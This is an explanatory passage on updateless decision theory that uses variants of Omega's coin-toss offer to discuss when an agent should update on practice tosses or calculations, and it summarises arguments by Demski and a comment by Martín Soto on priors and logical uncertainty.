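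They use a variant of Omega's offer to show what a good theory should do. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses of a coin with unknown bias, then tosses it again to decide whether to ask for $10 or pay $100. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse if the chance of being asked is above 10/11. For example, if every bias was equally likely at the start and ten practice tosses all land on the asking side, this chance is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

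The agent should therefore use the information that Omega holds fixed and ignore what Omega varies. If Omega's hypothetical case keeps the last digit of the 100-digit number at 7 and changes only whether the number is prime, the agent should use the 7. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build an agent that does this for calculations in general. A sensor reading is a clear observation, but an hour of thought changes many beliefs at once, and a full description of those beliefs is too long for a logical inductor to have assigned it a probability.

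A simpler rule would be to use the result of every calculation and ignore only the results of physical tosses. An agent that followed it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would pay Omega after a coin toss and not after computing an even digit, and it would still want to write a successor that paid. An updateless agent needn't ignore every later calculation. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto points out that it can choose a policy that depends on what it learns later, if its prior favours such a policy.

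Demski's more recent *Coherent Care* defends paying Omega because agents that accept such offers earn more on average. But it counts the need for a prior as a disadvantage of updateless decision theory. Causal and evidential decision theorists can work from their current beliefs, while an updateless agent also needs a set of starting beliefs, and Demski leaves open which mathematical truths those should include.
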